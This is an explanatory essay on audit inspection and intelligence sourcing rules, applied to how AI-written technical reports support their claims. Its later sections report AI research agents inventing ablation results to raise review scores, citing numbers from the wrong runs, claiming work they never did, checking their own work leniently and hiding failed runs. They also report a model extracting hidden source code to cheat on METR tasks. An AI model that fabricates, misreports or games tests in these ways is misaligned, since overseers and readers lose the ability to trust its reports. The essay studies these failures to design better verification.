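The PCAOB's main measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a section of its reports. This is the share of inspected audits in which the inspectors believe the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. The latest figures, in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), cover parts of 780 audits at 143 firms.

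| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

None of these is the failure rate for an average audit. Suppose a firm does 200 hard audits, 30 per cent of which would fail inspection, and 800 ordinary ones, 5 per cent of which would fail. In all, 100 of its 1,000 audits would fail, a true rate of 10 per cent. If inspectors open 48 hard files and 16 ordinary ones, they should expect about 15 failures, or 24 per cent. If they open 32 of each the next year, they should expect about 11, or just under 18 per cent, even though the firm's work is just as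 good as before.

Files that inspectors choose at random give a fairer picture of the average audit than files chosen for risk. The PCAOB expected 19 per cent of the random picks from 2024 to end up in Part I.A, against 37 per cent of the risk-based ones. In 2023 the figures were 39 and 40 per cent, so the audits that inspectors considered risky were hardly more likely to be deficient than those picked at random. The random group is probably fewer than 100 files a year, so some of its fall from 39 to 19 per cent may be due to chance.

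Luck is unlikely to explain the Big Four's improved inspection results in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report deficiency rates of 5 per cent each for Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG, with 64 audits inspected at each firm. That is about 20 deficient audits out of 256, compared with about 50 out of 255 the year before. EY, whose rate was 37 per cent in 2023, credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

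CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons to suspect that the regulator became more lenient. Extending the trend since 2022 gave about 17 per cent for 2025, and extending the steeper trend since 2023 gave 14, but the result was 8. The four reports are also dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The post suggests that some firms may have got findings removed this way, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

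The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23 per cent of the files it inspected in 2025, after 24 per cent in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2023, so its big improvement came a year earlier than the American one. An international survey of regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. But the American rate fell just as steeply at mid-sized firms as at the Big Four, which doesn't fit well with the most influential firms getting special treatment. Inspectors normally look at audits of the previous year's accounts, and firms had finished most of those before the SEC replaced the board, so the upheaval at the regulator could have softened the findings but can't have changed those audits.

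### Has inspection made audits better?

Deficiency rates can't show what has kept auditors honest, because the inspectors who apply the pressure also measure the result. Researchers need a separate measure of quality and a comparison group of uninspected auditors. That group is hard to find in the United States, since all auditors of listed companies came under the PCAOB at about the same time.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies that list shares in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors, but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls than those it could not. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation.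 The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. The main objection is that countries that admit American inspectors may also have been tightening their own supervision at the time. The measures are also indirect, since an auditor who is afraid of inspectors may issue warnings that the client doesn't deserve.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, dealt with that second problem. They followed the same firms over time to see what happened after inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. The firm then gave more clients failing opinions on their controls and charged higher fees, which suggests it was doing more work. The extra failing opinions included some for clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors, so at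 least some were deserved. The study compares harsher inspections with milder ones, so it can't show what would happen without inspections. A firm might also improve because its managers were already worried about the problems the inspectors found.

A third approach is to study whether people outside the audit respond to inspections. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Shroff (2020) found that foreign companies raised more outside finance and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors. Lenders and shareholders apparently trusted the accounts more, although this does not prove that the accounts had improved.

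Inspection may also have worked by driving out the worst firms. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these were generally worse than the ones that stayed. Overall, the research makes it likely that inspection improved audits, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

Company directors use the results. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that PCAOB staff interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's auditor, and heard that trends in the rates and comparisons between firms were particularly useful. These directors can replace the auditor, so a firm with a bad rate has to explain it to them.

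### The regulator since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The chair, Erica Williams, resigned on 22 July, and the SEC has since replaced all but one member of the board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent. In August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

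Enforcement against auditors has dropped. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions by the PCAOB and the SEC in 2025, down from 58, and $17.9 million in penalties, a fall of 66 per cent. The PCAOB brought 84 per cent of its actions before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned. Foreign firms and individuals paid 93 per cent of the penalties.

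Logothetis also wants to change inspections. He told an advisory group that inspectors should use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, and that this could mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). By contrast, Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* describes plans to concentrate less on individual files. Staff papers posted in August discuss inspections that start from a firm's own quality control system (PCAOB, 2026).

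Inspectors have good reason to start from a firm's quality control system, because one bad procedure can spoil hundreds of audits and they open only 64 at each of the largest firms. But a firm prepares the assessment of its own controls, and its records can be false, as the approvals in the BF Borgers files were. Accounting Today reports that George Botic, the only member left from the previous board, supported much of a package of changes to the quality control rules but objected to dropping a required quality control function at firms with more than 100 listed clients. The SEC approved the package on 2 November 2026.

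### Locked files, named partners and prison

Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also raised the penalties for tampering by creating two crimes. Anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started, can go to prison for up to 20 years. An auditor who knowingly and wilfully fails to keep audit papers can get up to ten years. Prosecutors had charged Andersen under an older law against corruptly persuading other people to destroy documents.

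Congress set the retention period for this offence at five years, but the SEC's rule requires seven. The PCAOB explains that, besides working papers, the rule covers "desk files", such as emails and memos, if they relate to the audit and contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. That narrows the gap that missing emails left in the Andersen case.

The act hasn't stopped people from changing files, since the Gol and KPMG alterations both came after it. Smaller cases have continued too. In February 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a partner and fined him $10,000 for altering working papers before two inspections and during an investigation, CPA Practice Advisor reports. But locking files does give auditors a clear rule that any unexplained change after the closing date is a violation, whether or not the new text is true.

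Since 2017 audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each listed company's audit. The rule was meant to make partners take more care. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared affected audits with others before and after the change and found no consistent improvement in quality. A partner's own firm and the PCAOB already knew who had signed, so publishing the name may have added little.

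Personal penalties probably deter deliberate fraud more than carelessness. At the 2025 rate, about 180 inspected audits had serious deficiencies, while the PCAOB finalised 37 enforcement actions that year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The two figures cover different audits, because cases take years, and most deficiencies involve no dishonesty. Still, a partner who cuts corners is far more likely to get a bad inspection result than to lose a licence, and is very unlikely to go to prison. The PCAOB can fine people and bar them from auditing listed companies, but only prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

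### How much work is a forgery?

Faking a convincing audit file should take a lot of work, because so many of its figures have to agree. BF Borgers avoided that work by copying genuine files from earlier years, whose figures already agreed.

Evidence from outside the firm is harder to fake. To get a false bank balance past R.K., somebody would have to intercept her request to the bank or forge the bank's reply, as happened at Parmalat. One person can invent a record of a planning meeting in a few minutes.

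The bigger obstacle to cheating may be the number of people who have to keep quiet. The PCAOB sanctioned 12 people over Deloitte Brazil, and KPMG's scheme ended because someone inside the firm reported it. BF Borgers needed fewer accomplices, since one employee could enter several people's approvals. If that employee had needed the reviewer's own password or fingerprint, the scheme would at least have required the reviewer's help.

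### Who inspects the analysts?

Intelligence analysis has no regulator like the PCAOB, and analysts have no licence to lose. The nearest equivalent is the evaluation of products against ICD 203. ODNI gives the agencies its rating criteria and chooses subjects or regions for its own review each year. The agencies use the results in training, and ODNI collects good examples for them to use in teaching.

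ODNI's directive sets no penalty for a product that scores badly. That may be sensible, because individual raters agreed poorly when researchers gave them a version of ODNI's scoring guide, and a penalty based on one rater's score would depend partly on chance. But without a penalty, an analyst who leaves out a source descriptor risks little beyond a supervisor's annoyance.

An analyst who thinks a product is biased or politically distorted can go to the analytic ombuds, a senior ODNI official who is supposed to be independent and hold no other post there. Analysts from other agencies must first use their own agency's procedure, unless they believe it won't keep their complaint confidential. The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes and open an inquiry, but the directive gives the ombuds no power to correct or withdraw a product.

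One inquiry became public. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate's intelligence committee that political considerations had affected work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that analysts working on Russia and those working on China had applied different standards, and that some officials had delayed or reshaped analysis. The system exposed the problem, but his report reached the senators two months after the vote.

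Congress is the closest thing intelligence analysis has to an outside inspector. Its intelligence committees have cleared staff who can read the sources, and their inquiries into the Iraq estimate and the 2017 assessment went deeper than any PCAOB inspection. These inquiries are rare and slow. Committees choose famous failures, so their findings are even weaker evidence about ordinary products than risk-based audit inspections are about ordinary audits. An everyday paper on the port of Karsa will probably never get such a review. Politics can also interfere, as when the House majority staff's report on the 2017 assessment stayed at the CIA for almost five years.

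Analysts, unlike auditors, can be checked by other agencies with access to much of the same evidence. ODNI tells analysts to bring significant disagreements to readers' attention. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and in 2017 the NSA recorded only moderate confidence that Putin had aspired to help Trump. Both dissents look better now than the majority view. A company has one auditor, and if the auditor's partners disagree, investors normally never hear about it.

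Outsiders can't tell from public information how well any of this works, or whether sourcing has improved since the first ICD 206 in 2007. ODNI's evaluation findings go to Congress and the agencies, and there is no public series of scores to compare with the PCAOB's deficiency rates.

### Which safeguard answers which failure?

| Safeguard | What it is best against | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
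| A reader who can open the source | Pointers that lead nowhere or to the wrong item | Few readers look |
| A checker from outside the team | Statements that go further than the evidence | Managers can overrule the checker, or fake the check |
| Outside inspection | Weak evidence and careless work across a whole firm | Inspectors open few files, and governments can weaken them |
| A file that nobody can quietly change | Records that somebody alters or destroys afterwards | Records that were false when the file closed |
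| A named person with a licence or liberty to lose | Deliberate falsification | Honest mistakes, and frauds that nobody finds |
| Evidence that outsiders hold | Invented documents and balances | Judgments, for which no outside record exists |
| A duty to keep contrary evidence | Omissions | Somebody has to read what the author kept |
| A rival with the same evidence | Overconfident conclusions | Rivals may share the same bad source |

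## How well do AI-written reports support their statements today?

The forgers at Deloitte Brazil and KPMG acted deliberately, but an AI-written report can mislead its readers without any intent to deceive. It may cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the sentence. It may also report some results accurately and leave out others that contradict them.

### References that don't exist

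Between December 2024 and June 2025, Deloitte Australia reviewed the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). The framework sets out how Australia penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found errors in the finished report and called them "hallucinations", meaning things a language model had made up.

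*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes the errors, which included three academic references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Emails that DEWR later released show one suspect reference, to pages 47 to 49 of a 2021 book that the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. Such an exact reference looks careful, so a reader has little reason to doubt it before trying to find the book.

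DEWR published a corrected version of Deloitte's report on 3 October 2025, which omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. It replaced that version with a further corrected one on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Deloitte also agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee (US$290,000 in Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, 2025). The firm disclosed that it had used tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. Accounting Times reports that DEWR had licensed and hosted the tools.

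Deloitte didn't attribute the errors to the AI tools. Deloitte and DEWR both said the corrections changed none of the findings or recommendations. Both had an interest in saying so, but it may well be true. If it is, the false references supported none of those findings or recommendations, and ODNI's rule against citing sources merely to show wide reading would have excluded them.

This was an assurance review of a government system, not a financial audit, so the PCAOB's rules on working papers didn't cover it. An auditor of a US listed company who drafts a working paper with a language model still has to meet the experienced-auditor test. ICS 206-01 is more specific and requires US intelligence analysts to cite the AI tool as a source. Deloitte's corrected report came close to meeting that requirement because it named the model. But naming the model would not have helped anyone find the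 false references. A GAO referencer who tried to open each reference would have found them all.

### Real sources that don't support the sentence

AI research assistants search the web, read what they find and write a report with links. Invented sources seem to be a smaller problem for them than inaccurate facts. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated reports from 14 language models on whether the links worked, whether the pages were relevant, and whether the cited facts were accurate. The links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three scores for every provider. When the models searched more deeply, accuracy fell while the other two scores stayed about the same. A reader who only checks whether a few links open will therefore overestimate how well the report is supported.

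*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also separates whether a cited source exists from whether it supports the claim, and collects results from earlier tests of support. One of these, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), sets 100 doctoral-level research tasks and counts a citation as accurate if the page supports the claim. By that test, 78 per cent of the citations by OpenAI Deep Research were accurate, and 94 per cent of those by Claude with web search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave the highest number of useful citations, about 111 per report, but its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's assistant.

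*ReportBench* (2025) got almost the same result for OpenAI Deep Research, with 79 per cent of its cited statements matching their sources. A typical report contained 88 such statements, so about 19 didn't match. The figure for o3, another OpenAI model, was only 31 per cent, although Deep Research ran on o3 and found about as many references. *ReportBench* attributes the gap to a separate writing stage that OpenAI had added to Deep Research. If so, the tool's citations improved because of how it drafted the report.

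Developers have since replaced all these models. The newest figures are from DRACO, a 2026 test of 100 tasks drawn from people's actual use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy. DRACO uses different tasks and grades reports against a rubric, so these scores don't show that research assistants have got worse.

The definition of support also affects the percentages. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If 60 of a report's 100 citations fully support their sentences, 30 partly support them and 10 don't support them at all, its average score is 0.5. A report with 75 citations that give full support and 25 that give none has the same average, though a reader would probably prefer the first report. A yes-or-no test could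 rate the first report at 60 or 90 per cent, depending on whether it counts partial support as support.

When an assistant divides the work among several AI agents, errors can also enter through the notes they pass to the agent that writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human labellers judge the report's sentences against these notes, so a sentence can pass even if the note misreports the web page. Each note numbers its own references, so source 3 in one note is a different page from source 3 in the next, and both the labellers and the writing agent can mix them up.

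In medical journals, human authors misreport about one citation in six. As far as such different tests can be compared, the 2025 figures for OpenAI Deep Research are slightly worse and the figure for Claude is much better.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

An agent that reports on its own experiments could in principle do better, since it has every log, but the obvious danger in 2025 was that it would ignore them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system in which an AI reviewer commented on the writing agent's drafts. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what that part contributes, the writing agent often made some up, and its review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent data didn't reliably stop this unless it also had enough real results to use.

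*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, compares AI agents' finished papers with their files. It gave nine agents 15 science papers, each with its code, its data and an idea for follow-up research that in nearly every case came from one of the paper's authors. Each agent had to write code, run experiments and produce a follow-up paper, with no time limit. The instructions required every number to be traceable to a log entry.

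OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 papers four times against a list of integrity criteria. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, and 114 failed.

| Agent | Papers that met every integrity criterion (of 15) | Papers that met at least 90% | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
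| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54% |

In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't done. Only two papers presented results as computed by the program when the agent had typed them into the code.

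Astra graded the papers and was also the top scorer, which is a reason to suspect its grades. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 and Astra had passed six, but Claude ranked the three groups of developers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents well ahead. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the total of 114 failures, which would have been lower with a more lenient judge.

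Some of the faults are small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and one agent claimed to have repeated an experiment ten times when it had done so nine times. The agents knew the rule and had the correct figures in their own files, though a reader might forgive the second error.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They excluded 45 that were only settings or text-extraction errors, and found a proper source for 158 of the remaining 211. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six weren't in the files at all. The sample deliberately included many numbers that their software had already matched, so it makes the papers look better than they were. Corrected for this, their figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results lacked the right source.

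In typical errors, a paper presented a baseline method's score as the new method's, or one run's result as the average of three. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead multiplier for a type of quantum operation, but the matching entry in the files was the 1.57 seconds a step had taken. None of the six missing numbers was clearly invented either. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing.

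A program that only searches the agent's files for the number in the paper accepts about nine in ten of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file, and tests whether nearby wrong values would match equally well. It approved 85 numbers, of which 78 were right. But it approved only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were also right. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95 per cent of the properly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

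The researchers ran their program on 99 papers. In its checks, 76 per cent of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra passed, as did 63 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 17 per cent from each of the other models, including Opus 5.5, which the judge had rated highly. They suggest that the judge looks at a few headline numbers and that Opus 5.5 gets those right.

They also conclude that the gap between agents is real, because the program recognised about half of the good numbers whichever agent wrote the paper. That evidence is weak because they drew about 40 per cent of each paper's sample from numbers the program had approved, which would make this share look similar across agents. Part of the gap may come from how clearly each agent labels its files.

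### Why two papers failed with their reviewers

A paper whose statements match its logs can still be poor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers, one about the personalities that language models can adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was given before. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful computers. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

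The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete manuscripts. But both sets of authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The problems were mainly in the research itself. Both agents began with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and spent the remaining days defending a weak negative result. The researchers read the model's raw output and the code, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a more attractive conclusion. In five cases a subagent, to which the main agent delegates work, made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five before the final draft.

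But one agent tried a few signals and concluded that no signals of that kind would work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Every number behind that conclusion could be right and the conclusion still unsupported, as with the leak log and the word "cut". The agent's own AI reviewer had made much the same criticism. The agents usually responded to such comments by adding caveats, and the other reviewer, David Africa, found the resulting prose so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

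This study covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting by Opus 4.8, but in *Into the Unknown* all 15 of the model's papers failed the integrity check and 12 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The results probably differ because the two teams were looking for different things. Kirgis and colleagues searched for deception, and it is easy to miss a standard deviation reported as an average when looking for that. The instruction to double-check may also have helped.

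### What developers measure themselves

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report released with the model in May, describes tests of whether the model uncritically reports flawed results and whether it summarizes its coding work honestly. Anthropic concluded that the model was much less likely than any of its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. The report also gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, two of them labeled "fabrication" and two "cheap verification skipped".

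Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 ranks the model as the company's most aligned so far on its automated behaviour audit. But it also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 5 met fewer of the integrity criteria than Opus 4.8 did. Both results can be true because Anthropic's audit covers many things besides accuracy, such as cooperation with misuse. But a customer who took "most aligned" to mean more accurate lab reports would have been wrong on the benchmark in *Into the Unknown*.

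*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evaluators in the May document come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results support the general worry, since twice as many papers passed when they changed the judge and its software.

### Accurate results from a selective record

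R.K. missed cheque 4424 because she started from the company's own list of outstanding cheques. Claude Fable 5, one of the agents in *Into the Unknown*, made the same mistake when checking its own work. It planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and based it on the launch program's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the detailed records of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

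The agent may also run far more analyses than it reports. In one case in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), Claude said it hadn't led with its strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as a finding. With 30 independent looks at data containing no effect, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. Claude's restraint was sensible, and disclosing the number of looks helped the reader judge the result. Other models and tasks produced more selective reporting.

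Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their own records show that they knew what they were doing. Once the researcher removed the selection that the task's rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement was left.

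In *Into the Unknown*, the judge recorded selective reporting on only 5 per cent of the relevant criteria. Selective reporting may be rare, or the judge may have trouble detecting it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists hiding negative results and making claims that nobody can trace to code or logs as separate failures. A judge that starts from the claims in a paper can find untraceable claims much more easily than hidden results.

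*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used AI agents as auditors to check claims from three research systems, including Kosmos, against the records of the work. One report gave the rate at which a program confused two rare classes of object as 34 per cent, when the correct figure was 43 per cent. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output and not in the main results table. In another report, the research agent had removed a warning that it had used the same data to choose its model and to test it. All three auditors missed this.

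## Which parts of these practices carry over to AI-written technical reports?

Most of the rules that auditors and intelligence analysts follow are about keeping records, and these carry over well because computers keep records with almost no effort. For example, auditors must keep any information that contradicts their conclusions. Under that rule, the agent that removed its warning about choosing and testing a model on the same data would have had to keep the warning in its run record, where a later reader could find it. Safeguards that depend on forgery being laborious, or on somebody who could lose a licence, do not carry over well.

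### Cite the log, not the agent's notes

ODNI tells analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. For a statement about an experiment, that source is the log or results file the program wrote as it ran. The agent's notes, earlier drafts and subagents' messages are summaries, and each can introduce errors.

An agent's notes can be wrong about whether an experiment worked. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored 119 existing records of agents at work, including eight attempts to speed up the training of a small language model and 20 attempts to improve a hardware design. Agents often took a result to be an improvement, but according to the logged scores, it beat the run's previous best in only 16 per cent of these cases on the speed task and 29 per cent on the design task. Later experiments on the speed task still built on 91 per cent of the supposed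 improvements. A report that cited the notes would list gains that never happened, even though every citation would lead to a real document.

ODNI also requires an unambiguous identifier for each source, and a file name is not enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a setting the agent had chosen, not a result. A usable evidence pointer gives the run, the file and the value's label inside the file, plus the code version if the statement is about code. For example, "All 212 tests pass" may be true of an earlier version but not of the one the reviewer is about to accept.

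The condition about a usable form matters too, because a training log can have a million lines. Most readers will do better with a short results file that a program calculated from the log. The run record then has to include that program, so that a checker can trace the results back to the log.

### A score that needs a descriptor

For a test score, a source descriptor should give the number of tasks and runs, who ran the test, and any scoring decision that changes the result a lot.

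METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. One of its measures is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

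| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three figures come from the same model and the same set of tasks. The middle one is the least certain, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Its upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

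The statement "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours" has a working pointer and matches its source. A reader who saw 71 hours in another report would still think that one of the figures was wrong or that the model had improved sixfold. A descriptor could explain the difference in three sentences: "This figure comes from METR's standard method, which counts attempts with detected cheating as failures. Discarding those attempts gives about 71 hours, and accepting them gives over 270. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust."

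ODNI's rule that analysts take descriptors from the source document suits AI-written reports, because an agent that rewrites a warning may soften it.

An agent's own results need descriptors as well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reproduces an agent's notes on an attempt to improve a language model through further training. Before training, the model scored 0.473 on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The agent at first used only 50 of the test's 541 prompts, and a score of 0.52 looked like progress. But with 50 prompts the standard error, roughly the typical size of a chance error, was 0.07, which is larger than the apparent gain. The agent then switched to all 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to 0.021, and concluded that its training recipe was the problem. A report that gave the 0.52 without the number of prompts and the standard error would have misled its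 readers.

### Five runs, and a sixth

Suppose an agent writes:

> The new training method cut error by 3.1% over five runs.

Error measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers, so lower is better. The agent ran each method five times because training involves random choices. Its lead schedule lists the runs behind the figure, and each run number is cross-referenced to a run record.

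| Old method | Error | New method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A1 | 0.842 | Run B1 | 0.819 |
| Run A2 | 0.851 | Run B2 | 0.824 |
| Run A3 | 0.838 | Run B3 | 0.811 |
| Run A4 | 0.847 | Run B4 | 0.822 |
| Run A5 | 0.842 | Run B5 | 0.814 |
| **Mean** | **0.844** | **Mean** | **0.818** |

A checking program can now do what R.K. did with her tick marks. It compares each error with the results file for that run, recalculates the two means, and confirms that the runs used the same data and settings apart from the method. Then it calculates the improvement as (0.844 − 0.818) ÷ 0.844 = 0.031, or 3.1 per cent, and the statement passes every check.

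The marks still need a legend, because a badge labelled "verified" could mean that the program found the right run, or only that it found the same digits somewhere in the files. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) has a better kind of mark, a "number audit" that compares every figure in the paper with the raw logs. Its author plans to publish the audit and the logs with the final version, which would let readers repeat the check. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), a program with read-only access to the records produces each value, and the software inserts it into the text, so nobody types the results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think that inserting values this way would have prevented most of the misattributed numbers they found.

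But the agent in the example had started six runs of the new method and left out the sixth, B6, which had an error of 1.120. With B6 included, the new method's mean error is 0.868, 2.9 per cent worse than the old method's.

The checking program couldn't find B6 because it started from the lead schedule, just as R.K. missed a cheque by starting from the company's list. The equivalent of her bank statement is a list of every run started, kept where the agent can't edit it. Shared computers usually have a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines and logs each one. If its log has six jobs for the new method, the checker can ask what happened to the sixth. The bill for rented computers is another outside record. If every run takes four hours, the ten runs in the lead schedule account for 40 hours, so a bill for 44 hours suggests there was an eleventh run.

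Each record partly covers a weakness in the other. An agent can put several runs into one job, which may look normal in the scheduler's log but not on the bill. Neither record helps if the agent also had access to a machine the checker doesn't know about.

An agent's own records, however well organized, can't replace a list of runs kept independently of the agent. One of the agents in *Into the Unknown* kept a log of its attempts and the records of 60 training runs, the number the plan required, with five for each of 12 configurations. But the agent assembled these records itself, so a reader can't tell from them whether there were other runs.

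Leaving out B6 may have been reasonable. If a power cut had corrupted the run, its score would be meaningless, and the agent would only need to record the reason, as an auditor must for a late addition to a file. The reason is more convincing if the agent wrote the rule for excluding runs before it saw any scores. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses such advance plans for its registered studies, with a numbered amendment for each later change.

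If the computer worked properly, the new method sometimes fails, and an honest report could say, "The new method's error was 3.1% lower on average in five of six runs. The sixth failed, with an error of 1.120." Some readers would still want the method because they can discard a failed model and train another, but others can train only one. The original sentence doesn't give either group enough information to decide.

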